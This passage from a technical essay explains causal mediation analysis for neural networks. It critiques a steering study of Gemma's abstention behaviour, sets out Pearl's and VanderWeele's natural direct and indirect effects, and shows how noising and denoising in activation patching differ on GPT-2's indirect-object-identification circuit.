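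VanderWeele's work does not support such percentages in general. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator and a Binary Outcome* attributes the rare-outcome condition for logistic models to VanderWeele and Vansteelandt. This experiment did not meet that condition, because the model abstained on more than a quarter of the questions without steering and on two thirds of them at strength −2.

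The supplement happens to contain a small example of rescaling. To check whether easy questions explained the result, the researchers repeated the analysis with a measure of each question's difficulty. Every question appeared at every steering strength, so difficulty was unrelated to steering, and adding it to a linear regression would have left c unchanged. In the logistic regression, c moved from −0.824 to −0.840. The reported effect of difficulty (−1.06) and the standard deviation of difficulty (0.32) imply that rescaling alone would increase the size of c by about 1.7%, to −0.838. With a difficulty score based on Gemma's own answers, the same calculation gives −0.832, and the reported value is −0.833.

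These repeat analyses attributed 71.0% and 70.5% of the total effect to the confidence route, which Kumaran and colleagues take as evidence that the result is robust. The analyses do show that difficulty, as measured, was not producing the association. However, they used only the confidence mediator, and their parts nearly added up to the total. The confidence part of −0.60 and the direct part of −0.30 sum to about −0.89, against a total of −0.84. Most of the excess in the main analysis therefore came from adding the policy mediator. In a linear system, a second mediator splits the same total into more parts, so the −0.22 for policy would have reduced the other two parts by the same amount overall. Here the confidence part shrank by only 0.05, and the direct part grew slightly. Rescaling could cause this if the policy mediator explains much of the remaining variation in abstention, which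 it may well do because the researchers calculated it from abstentions.

The total effect is close to linear. In log-odds, abstention rose by 1.62 between no steering and strength −2, and fell by 1.65 between no steering and strength +2. The effect of confidence on abstention is not linear for an individual question. The model switches from answering to abstaining at a particular confidence level, and small changes in confidence on either side of that level have no effect. The coefficient b₁ averages over many questions with different switching points, and no individual question follows its slope.

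The reply does not address interaction. The logistic regression has no term for an interaction between steering and confidence, so it treats a given shift in confidence as having the same effect on the log-odds at every steering strength. But the policy mediator is meant to measure changes in how confidence maps to abstention. If steering changes the slope of that mapping, the effect of confidence depends on steering, which is an interaction. If steering only raises or lowers the whole curve, that is a direct effect. Neither is a separate route that can be added to the others. Taken at face value, a policy route that carries 26% of the effect would be evidence that the additive model does not fit.

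### What the mediators measure

The confidence shift has a more basic problem. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest probability. It therefore abstains whenever option 5 has a higher probability than the best real answer, in other words whenever the margin is below zero. The calibration step divides all the logits by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. And the confidence shift is exactly the change in the margin:

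margin with steering = margin without steering + confidence shift

The original margin and the confidence shift together determine whether the model abstains on each question. A shift of −0.2 makes the model abstain if the original margin was 0.1 but not if it was 0.3. The link from mediator to outcome is therefore the decoding rule, which the researchers already knew and did not need a regression to find.

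The logistic regression did not include the original margin, so its coefficient b₁ depends on how widely the margins varied across questions. If most of them had been close to zero, a small shift would have changed many choices and b₁ would have been large. The same decoding rule would have produced a smaller b₁ if the margins had been widely spread.

For the same reason, the regression's direct effect cannot be read as an effect of steering that bypasses the margin. Steering can change the chosen token only by changing the output probabilities, so the true direct effect is zero once we know the steered margin, yet the regression gave −0.32.

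The first leg has a similar overlap, because the researchers built the steering vector from the difference between high-margin and low-margin questions and then used the change in the margin as the mediator. Steering raised the margin, with a₁ = 0.107 per unit. This confirms that the vector affects the quantity they chose it to track, which was not guaranteed, but it can't show that the margin represents an internal sense of confidence.

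The five probabilities sum to one, so the best answer's probability can rise just because option 5 (abstaining) has become less likely. Without steering, confidence averaged 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. Suppose steering only lowered the logit of option 5, until its probability was 0.11. The other four probabilities would grow in proportion, leaving the model's preferences among those answers unchanged, and the best answer's would rise to 0.44. The confidence shift would be 0.21, which is also what a₁ predicts at strength +2. A lower tendency to output "5" and an increase in confidence could therefore look identical in this analysis. The negative correlation between changes in the two probabilities (r = −0.89), which Kumaran and colleagues interpret as a coordinated shift of confidence, is consistent with either explanation.

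The policy shift comes even later in the process, because its curves are fitted to the abstentions. A mediator should be a cause of the outcome, but the researchers needed the outcomes of the steered runs to calculate this one. The curves also use only the confidence in the best real answer. If steering lowers the probability of option 5 while that confidence stays the same, the fitted curve moves, which counts as a change of policy even though the decoding rule is fixed.

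Kumaran and colleagues make a closely related argument about another part of their study, in which they told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. They found that confidence measured under those instructions was "post-decisional", meaning that it already incorporated the threshold. In GPT-4o, this confidence measure had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the threshold itself had a correlation of only 0.11. They therefore used confidence from an earlier phase, in which the model saw only the four answers and could not abstain. The mediators in the steering analysis, however, come from prompts that included the option to abstain.

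The paper lists two assumptions behind its mediation analysis: that nothing confounds steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence before confidence changes abstention. The first holds because the researchers set the steering strength themselves. The second fails for the mediators they used, because the output probabilities are the last step before the choice and the policy curves depend on the choices. They also didn't intervene on any mediator, so even with better mediators, something could still confound the mediator and the outcome.

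### What the steering result shows by itself

The steering experiment is a causal intervention, and its main result does not depend on the mediation analysis. Increasing the strength of this vector in the middle layers from −2 to +2 lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 59.5 percentage points. The total effect c expresses the same change in log-odds per unit of steering. The log-odds of abstaining fell from 0.69 to −2.59, and dividing that change by four units gives −0.82.

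The experiment shows that the model's activations contain a direction that can control abstention, but not whether that direction represents confidence. As steering increased from −2 to +2, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. So the vector did not make the model better at finding correct answers. A model that became more confident would answer harder questions and make more mistakes, but so would one that only became less willing to choose option 5.

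The way the vector was made leaves both possibilities open. The high-margin questions had an average confidence of 0.64 in the chosen answer and 0.12 in abstaining, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the low-margin questions, so the vector probably captures some of both differences.

Another result in the supplement suggests that abstention depends on more than the measured confidence. Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier to predict abstention from Gemma's activations just before it answered, using prompts without the option to abstain. After controlling for the output probabilities and the confidence the model expressed in words, they found that the activations still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen abstention higher than a randomly chosen answer, so guessing would give 0.5.) Controls for question difficulty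 and content barely reduced the AUROC. They leave open what this extra information is. A vector taken from the same position in the prompt could carry some of it.

The best evidence for the paper's interpretation comes from outside the mediation analysis. Gemma's confidence when it had only four options predicted whether it would abstain once the fifth became available. After controlling for difficulty, each 0.1 increase in confidence was associated with 43% lower odds of abstaining. This confidence measure cannot include the probability of option 5, which was not available in that phase. The relationship is still only a correlation, and other properties of a question could affect both confidence and abstention.

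Researchers could use the same separation in a steering experiment by adding the vector to prompts with only the four real answers and checking whether the model becomes more confident in its best one. They could also keep the fifth option and recalculate the probabilities over the other four, as in the supplement's analysis of unsteered runs. If steering only suppressed option 5, the recalculated probabilities would not change. If they did change, the first leg would no longer be true by construction, but measuring the second would still require intervening on confidence.

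## Direct and indirect effects defined without linearity

A product of coefficients defines the indirect effect by how researchers estimate it, so the definition fails when the equations are not linear. In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed defining direct and indirect effects as differences between outcomes under specified conditions, some of them hypothetical. Pearl gave the idea a formal notation in 2001. These definitions use no coefficients, so they apply to any function, including a neural network.

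M(x) is the value the mediator takes when the treatment is x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when we set the treatment to x and the mediator to m. Substituting M(x*) for m gives Y(x, M(x*)), the outcome with the treatment at x and the mediator at the value it takes under treatment x*. If x and x* are the same, the mediator has the value it would have had anyway, so Y(1, M(1)) is the outcome under treatment. If they differ, the treatment and the mediator value come from different conditions. In the aspirin example, Y(0, M(1)) is a patient's recovery without the drug but with as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had been given the drug.

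Each effect is a difference between two such terms:

| Effect | Definition | Value in a linear system |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | c' + ab |
| Controlled direct, at m | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | c' |
| Pure direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | c' |
| Total direct | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | c' |
| Pure indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | ab |
| Total indirect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | ab |

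For a group of people or prompts, the effect is the average of the individual differences.

The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for everyone, and in a nonlinear system the effect can depend on that value. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, describes employers who prefer men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones. The controlled direct effect of sex on hiring then has one sign at high pay and the opposite sign at low pay. The pure direct effect instead keeps each person's mediator at the value it would have at baseline. Pearl compares this to a US court asking, in a discrimination case, whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

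There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding a variable constant cannot block the direct path. Robins and Greenland solved this by leaving the treatment unchanged and varying only the mediator, which gives the indirect effects in the table.

The last column follows from the linear equations, M = aX + e1 and Y = c'X + bM + e2. Substituting gives

Y(x, M(x*)) = c'x + abx* + (b·e1 + e2)

The bracket is the same in all four conditions for any one case, so it cancels in every difference. Pearl notes that this holds even when M and Y share a hidden cause, because the definitions are based on how the system works and not on a regression. In the earlier artificial example, M = X + U and Y = U. The outcome is U in all four conditions, so every effect is zero, although the regressions gave an indirect effect of 1. The definitions also give the right answer if M causes X instead. Changing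 X then does not change M, so the indirect effect is zero, but a regression of M on X still gives a nonzero slope.

Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, while VanderWeele uses it for the total indirect effect. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, follows VanderWeele's usage and describes it as common in the mediation literature. Pearl objects that the total indirect effect measures a change in the opposite direction from the total and direct effects, since it starts from the treated condition and moves the mediator back. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural" or "total natural" each time. The pure and total indirect effects are equal in a linear system.

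### Who gets the interaction?

Suppose that M = 2X and Y = X + M + 0.5XM. The treatment moves the mediator from 0 to 2, and the outcomes in the four conditions are:

| | Mediator at M(0) = 0 | Mediator at M(1) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 4 |

The pure direct effect is 1 and the pure indirect effect is 2, but the total effect is 4. The missing unit appears only when treatment and mediator both change. To see where it belongs, we can add and subtract Y(1, M(0)) in the definition of the total effect:

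total = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

total = total indirect + pure direct

The total indirect effect is 3, one more than the pure indirect effect. That difference is the mediated interaction, so

total = pure direct + pure indirect + mediated interaction

or 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. Written out in full, the mediated interaction is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)), which treats X and M symmetrically. Nothing in the formula assigns it to one route or the other. If we leave it out of the mediator's share, M carries 2 of the 4 units, or 50%. If we include it, M carries 3 of the 4, or 75%.

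A product of coefficients can still produce both indirect effects if the equation for Y includes an interaction term. If M rises by a and Y = c'X + bM + hXM, the pure indirect effect is ab, the total indirect effect is a(b + h) and the mediated interaction is ah. The direct effect becomes c' + hM(0), so, as Pearl notes, it can exist even when c' is zero.

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition also splits the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect at some reference level of the mediator and a "reference interaction", which comes from the difference between the mediator's baseline value and that level. If the mediator in the example were 1 + 2X, its baseline value would be 1 and the pure direct effect would be 1.5. With a reference level of 0, the controlled direct effect is 1 and the reference interaction is 0.5. With a reference level of 1, they are 1.5 and 0. *Decomposition of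 the total effect for two mediators* calls the choice of reference level arbitrary.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give an indirect effect, because the difference can also include the reference interaction. Suppose that M is always 1, whatever the treatment X, and that Y = XM. The total effect is 1 and the controlled direct effect with M fixed at 0 is 0, so the difference is 1, even though X never changes M. Miles calls this difference the portion eliminated, and says that it is useful for policy but has no mediation interpretation. Similarly, deleting a component of a network can abolish an effect that the component does not transmit.

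### AND and OR

Interaction can account for the whole effect. In the AND case, let M = X and Y = XM, so that Y is 1 only if X and M are both 1. Changing only the treatment X or only the mediator M from 0 to 1 leaves Y at 0. Pearl's aspirin patient is an example, because the treatment had neither a direct nor an indirect effect but the patient still recovered. In the OR case, Y is 1 if either X or M is 1, as when a drug cures a disease and also leads the patient to take a second drug that would have cured it on its own.

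| | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Mediated interaction | Total | Share mediated, without and with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + M + 0.5XM, M = 2X | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 50%, 75% |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0%, 100% |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 100%, 0% |

In the OR case, each pure effect equals the total effect, so adding them counts one cure twice, and the interaction of −1 corrects for this. The share mediated can therefore be anything from none to all of the effect, even though every number in the table is exact.

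Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction often corresponds to a recognisable mechanism. For example, clownfish are all born male, but in a group of males, one changes sex and can then produce offspring with another male. The group of males is X, the change of sex is M and offspring are Y. Reproduction requires both a female and a male, so the effect is entirely mediated interaction.

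In their medical example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues. The inflammation would subside without reflux, so its effect depends on the exposure still being there. Radiation damage to the gonads, by contrast, is permanent and causes infertility long after the exposure ends, so its effect is a pure indirect effect. In both cases the exposure acts through the damage, so there are good reasons to count the interaction as mediated, even though the pure indirect effect of reflux would be zero.

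### An exact sum by choice of baseline

The pure direct and total indirect effects always add up to the total effect, because the term they share cancels. The same is true of the total direct and pure indirect effects. In the numerical example, where the total effect is 4, these sums are 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. The pure direct and pure indirect effects add up to only 3, while the total direct and total indirect effects add up to 5.

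Choosing between the exact sums means choosing a baseline. If we relabel the conditions so that the treated one comes first, moving only the mediator takes the outcome from 4 to 1. The pure indirect effect of this reverse change is −3, which is the original total indirect effect with its sign flipped. Pearl therefore writes the total effect as the direct effect of the forward change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The untreated condition is an obvious baseline in a drug trial, but we have no similar reason to start from "nurse" rather than "man".

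The cancellation works on any scale, including log-odds:

log[odds(1, M(1)) / odds(0, M(0))] = log[odds(1, M(1)) / odds(1, M(0))] + log[odds(1, M(0)) / odds(0, M(0))]

In the previous section, the parts of a logistic regression added up to more than the total. That does not happen here, because all the terms are outcomes of the same system, measured in the same units, and none comes from a separate regression that omits M.

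Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used this version in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* to study models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" leaves open whether each of them pushed one separately. The treatment replaced a verb phrase of the first kind with one of the second, and the outcome was the log-odds of "does not follow" against "follows". The mediator was a neuron or a group of neurons, at every token position. The researchers ran the model on the changed sentence, reset the neurons to their values under the original sentence, and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

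In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average total effect was 0.86 and a single neuron had an average indirect effect of 0.67. By the exact sum of direct and indirect effects, the direct effect with that neuron held at baseline was about 0.18. Ban and colleagues point out that Vig and colleagues had paired the pure direct effect with the pure indirect effect, which are certain to add up to the total effect only in a linear model, and call this a potential shortcoming for neural networks.

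The total indirect effect closes the gap by counting the interaction as part of the neuron's contribution. The 0.67 is the amount lost when only that neuron is reset to baseline, and some of it may depend on changes elsewhere in the network. The sum also holds only for one mediator at a time. If an effect needed two neurons together, resetting either would remove all of it, so each neuron's indirect effect would equal the total effect.

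### What mediation is enough for, and what it is needed for

Pearl interprets the pure indirect effect as the part of the effect that mediation is sufficient to produce, since it is the change that occurs when only the mediator responds. He interprets the total indirect effect as the part for which mediation is necessary, since it disappears if the mediator stops responding. In the AND case, mediation is necessary for the whole effect but sufficient for none of it, and the OR case is the reverse.

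He works through an example with invented data from a randomised trial of an educational programme, in which M is whether a student does more than three hours of homework a week and Y is whether they pass the exam:

| | Pass rate, less homework | Pass rate, more homework | Share doing more homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% | 75% |

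Overall, 24% of students pass without the programme and 70% pass with it, a total effect of 46 percentage points. The programme raises the share of students doing more homework by 35 points. Without the programme, doing more homework raises the pass rate by 10 points, so the pure indirect effect is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points, or 7.6% of the total effect. With the programme, doing more homework raises the pass rate by 40 points, so the total indirect effect is 0.35 × 40 = 14 points, or 30.4% of the total effect.

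A school that replaces the programme with a cheaper scheme to encourage homework should expect a gain of 3.5 points from the scheme, while one that keeps the programme but removes its effect on homework should expect to lose 14 points. The percentage of the benefit due to homework therefore depends on which of these two changes is being considered.

These calculations are instances of what Pearl calls the mediation formula:

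pure direct = Σ over m of [E(Y | X = 1, m) − E(Y | X = 0, m)] × P(m | X = 0)

pure indirect = Σ over m of E(Y | X = 0, m) × [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)]

Here E(Y | x, m) is the average outcome among cases with treatment x and mediator value m, and P(m | x) is the share of cases under treatment x whose mediator has the value m. The direct effect weights the programme's benefit at each level of homework by how common that level is without the programme, which gives 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32 points. The formula for the indirect effect replaces a times b, combining the treatment's effect on the mediator with the mediator's effect on the outcome but allowing both to vary with M.

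Pearl also uses the distinction to explain the long dispute between the product and difference methods. The difference method is meant to measure the total effect minus the direct effect, which is the necessary part, while the product method is meant to measure the sufficient part. He argues that each method is based on a legitimate intuition and that nobody had to choose between them in linear systems.

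The difference can also depend on the outcome's baseline probability. Pearl takes a logistic model in which a, b and c' are all 0.5 and M has almost no random variation. The coefficients alone would assign a third of the effect to the mediator (0.25 out of 0.75). At a baseline of 12%, his formulas give a sufficient share of 28% and a necessary share of 39%. At 88%, the shares are 40% and 27%. The two routes reinforce each other near the bottom of the logistic curve, as in the AND case, while near the top either route alone brings the probability most of the way to 1, as in the OR case. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, and both shares are one third at any baseline.

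### Two worlds at once

The pure direct effect requires each student's result with the programme but with the homework they would have done without it. We cannot observe that result for any student. The homework calculation combined the pass rates of students on the programme with the homework habits of students not on it, which relies on an assumption that the data cannot support.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe Y(1, M(0)) as a cross-world counterfactual and point out that it does not correspond to any experiment on the treatment and the mediator. Randomising both variables gives the average of Y(1, m) for each value of m, and randomising the treatment alone gives the distribution of M(0), but neither experiment shows which values of Y(1, m) and M(0) belong to the same person.

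Suppose half of a population would have M = 1 without treatment and the other half would have M = 0. Under treatment, nobody would recover with M = 0 and half would recover with M = 1. If those who would recover are the people who would have M = 1 without treatment, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.5. If they are the other half, it is 0. If the two traits are unrelated, it is 0.25. Any experiment on X and M would give the same averages in all three populations.

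The mediation formula assumes that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), perhaps after adjusting for measured characteristics. This is called the cross-world independence assumption. Miles notes that the data cannot falsify it, and that experimenters cannot enforce it without randomising the mediator, which hides the treatment's effect on the mediator. Without the assumption, researchers can only put limits on the answer. For binary mediators and outcomes, Robins and colleagues give the tightest possible limits, which are 0 and 0.5 in this example.

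They also show that the assumption can fail even when M and Y are unconfounded at each value of X. Their hypothetical example concerns ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness that sometimes sets off an immune reaction harmful to sight. People in a trial (X = 1) are randomly given ivermectin or a placebo, and a clinic offers them drugs to suppress the reaction. People outside the trial (X = 0) decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin and have no access to the clinic. M is taking ivermectin and Y is poor vision. People vary in how willing they are to take medicines. In the trial, willingness affects vision because willing patients accept the clinic's drugs, but it cannot affect who gets ivermectin. Outside the trial, it affects who takes ivermectin but has no other effect on vision. M and Y are therefore unconfounded in each group, but the mediation formula fails because M(0) and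 Y(1, m) both depend on willingness.

A more familiar obstacle arises when the treatment changes a variable L that affects both M and Y. The mixed condition requires L to have its baseline value when it acts on M and its treated value when it acts on Y. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. Pearl showed that natural effects cannot be identified from data when one is present, and Miles adds that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot rule one out.

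One reply is to estimate interventional effects instead, which replace each person's own M(0) with a random draw from the M(0) values of people with the same baseline characteristics. Miles's example compares two HIV drug regimens, and the mediator is how reliably patients take their pills. A patient on one regimen would have to take pills as reliably as a randomly chosen, similar patient would on the other. Interventional effects need no cross-world assumption, and researchers can estimate them even when there is a recanting witness.

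However, the random draw breaks the link between a person's mediator and that person's other characteristics. Interventional direct and indirect effects therefore add up to a total effect with randomly drawn mediators, which need not equal the ordinary total effect. Miles also shows that the interventional indirect effect can be non-zero when no individual has an indirect effect. This can happen in the earlier example, where X raises M in one half of the cases but M affects Y only in the other half. If M is 0 without treatment and researchers cannot tell the halves apart, the draw gives some of the second half the raised mediator values of the first. The interventional indirect effect is then 1, the same as the product of the average coefficients, although X affects nobody's outcome through M.

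Robins and colleagues prefer to redefine the treatment. They suppose it has separable components, one that acts through the mediator and one that does not, and that a future trial could vary them independently. A version of Pearl's drug that no longer caused headaches would be one such component. This makes the claim testable, but only if someone can make the separated treatment.

### Running the mixed condition

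The cross-world objection applies to people because, as Pearl puts it, there is "no way to rerun history". Researchers can rerun a network, so they can obtain all four outcomes for a single prompt:

1. Run the baseline prompt, saving M(0) and recording Y(0, M(0)).
2. Run the changed prompt, saving M(1) and recording Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the changed prompt again with the component's output set to M(0), which gives Y(1, M(0)).
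4. Run the baseline prompt again with the output set to M(1), which gives Y(0, M(1)).

The mediation formula and its independence assumptions are then unnecessary, because M(0) and Y(1, M(0)) come from the same prompt. An early activation that feeds both the component and the later layers is a recanting witness, but it is not a problem either, because the saved output reflects its baseline value and the rest of the third run uses its treated value, as the definition requires. Drawing the saved output from a randomly chosen baseline prompt would instead estimate an interventional effect and bring back the mismatched pairs.

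The effects can therefore be identified, although a mixed run may not put the network in a meaningful state. The researcher still has to choose which effect to report. The third run gives the pure direct and total indirect effects, and the fourth gives the pure indirect and total direct effects. A researcher who does only one of these two runs cannot measure the mediated interaction, and so cannot tell how much the answer depends on that choice.

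Averaging over prompts can hide the interaction even when a study makes both runs. If a component follows the AND pattern on half the prompts and the OR pattern on the other half, the average pure direct and pure indirect effects are each 0.5, and the average total effect is 1. The mediated interactions of +1 and −1 cancel, so the averages look like those of a linear system in which the component carries half the effect, although no single prompt behaves that way. Researchers can detect this by calculating the interaction for each prompt before averaging.

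## What activation patching measures

An activation patching experiment usually includes three of the four runs just described, one on each prompt and one of the two mixed runs. Most studies use tasks with a right answer, so researchers call the treated prompt "clean" and the baseline prompt "corrupted".

| Run | Prompt | Component's output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(1, M(1)) |
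| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(0, M(0)) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y(0, M(1)) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y(1, M(0)) |

### Two directions, two effects

Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the component's clean output. The researcher compares the result with the corrupted run:

denoising effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = pure indirect effect

Noising starts from the clean prompt and gives the component its corrupted output. The comparison is with the clean run:

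noising effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = total indirect effect

The noising effect minus the denoising effect is therefore the mediated interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this correspondence for transformers. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, whereas Vig and colleagues use that name for the denoising effect.

Many researchers report results for one patching direction without mentioning that the other could give a different result. Stolfo and colleagues inserted activations from one arithmetic question into a run on another and called the result "the indirect effect". Noising has since become more common, and it is the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a patching library for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The library's documentation calls denoising "the symmetric choice", but it also links noising to necessity and denoising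 to sufficiency, which the AND and OR cases show are different properties.

### How the bypass produces interaction

The residual stream is the reason that the two effects differ. Let h be a head's output and r everything else in the stream at that point, which is the head's bypass. Later layers receive only the sum, r + h. If the subscript 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted, they receive these sums in the four runs:

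- clean: r₁ + h₁
- corrupted: r₀ + h₀
- denoising: r₀ + h₁
- noising: r₁ + h₀

Patching changes h but leaves r as it was.

Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network applies to this sum to produce the logit difference. If Ψ were linear, swapping h₀ for h₁ would have the same effect with either value of r, and the interaction would be zero. But the later layers contain attention, MLP blocks and normalisation, which are all nonlinear.

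Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the interaction. Write δ_M = h₁ − h₀ for the change in the component and δ_B = r₁ − r₀ for the change in its bypass. The four sums are the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are δ_M and δ_B. Denoising and noising both measure the change in Ψ along δ_M, but from starting points that are δ_B apart. The effects differ to the extent that the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes as we move along δ_B. A change in slope is a second derivative, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives

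interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. In the earlier example Y = (X + M)², the second derivative is 2 and both changes are 1, so the formula gives 2. That is the number of units that appeared only when X and M changed together.

The formula also gives an upper bound:

|interaction| ≤ length of δ_M × length of δ_B × greatest curvature in the parallelogram

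The interaction must therefore be small if the two prompts produce similar activations and the curvature is moderate. If the activations are very different, the interaction can be large but doesn't have to be. For six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when the average curvature stays about the same.

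The interaction is exactly zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the outcome add. Effects often add in transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into network weights. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Of 129 compiled programs in one public collection, 99 had no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Researchers use such models to test methods for finding circuits, because the correct circuit is known. A method that ignores interaction could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

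### The no-interaction assumption

Vig and colleagues, who brought this kind of analysis to language models in 2020, found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. They called this surprising in such a nonlinear model and showed that it would follow if the pure and total indirect effects were equal for every prompt.

They checked this condition on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The treatment changed "she" to "he", and the outcome compared the probabilities of "was screaming" and "was caring". They plotted one indirect effect against the other for every attention head and every sentence. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78. The two effects were about equal on average, but the line left 22% of the variation unexplained.

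Vaidyanathan and colleagues attributed the near-equality to the small change in the prompt, a single pronoun. They then ranked all the heads in several models by each effect, using exact patching. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural. The correlation was 0.603 for a gender-bias task taken from Vig and colleagues, and 0.513 for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the correlation for the year task fell to 0.10.

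A correlation over all heads can exaggerate the practical problem, because most heads have effects near zero and their order hardly matters. But the two rankings also have different top heads, as the next example shows.

Similar prompts may not fully explain the high correlations. On one task, where the model picks one of two names, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used new ones. Swapping the names produces another valid prompt with the opposite answer, so either prompt could serve as the clean one. Noising with one prompt as the clean one is the same experiment as denoising with the other as the clean one. If the data contain each pair in both orders, the average noising and denoising effects must be equal, however large the interaction is on each prompt. A high correlation on such data is therefore weak evidence that the effects add.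 The year task lacks this symmetry because its corrupted prompt always replaces the last two digits of the first year with 01. Its two rankings disagree, even though its corrupted prompt also changes very little text.

### The indirect-object-identification circuit

The name task that Munigety used is called indirect object identification. The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a study identifying 26 heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task. This circuit has become a standard reference for testing patching methods, partly because they found it by hand and tested groups of heads as well as single ones.

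Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this information to make the name mover heads pay less attention to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers become important when the main ones are disabled.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same sentence with three new names, so no name was repeated. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

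| Head | Role | Pure indirect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

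L9H9 is the most important head in the model when measured by denoising, but noising it lowers the metric by only 0.294. For L9H6, the measured effect changes sign between the two directions. Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run helps the right answer, but so does removing that output from the clean run. If only one direction were used, this head would appear helpful under denoising or harmful under noising.

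L5H5, L3H0 and L8H6 have almost no pure effect, and nearly everything that noising detects in them is interaction. These heads pass on information about which name is repeated, but the corrupted prompts have three new names and contain neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring the signal "ignore the second name" therefore cannot make the name movers copy "Mary". This is the AND pattern, in which both the signal and the names are needed. The output of L9H9, by contrast, carries the name itself, so it has a large effect in any prompt.

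When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, so that both prompts contain the same ones, the interaction mostly disappears on average and the ranking of heads changes again. Noising then places all four induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which it ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses new names. So the choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads seem to belong to the circuit, even when the model, task and method stay the same.

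The pure effect also varies a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average.

### Self-repair

A negative interaction like L9H9's means the head matters less when the rest of the network is working normally. Researchers saw signs of this before anyone described it as interaction. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer's attention output at a time by replacing it with output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer.

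Later layers partly made up for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers warn that a small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

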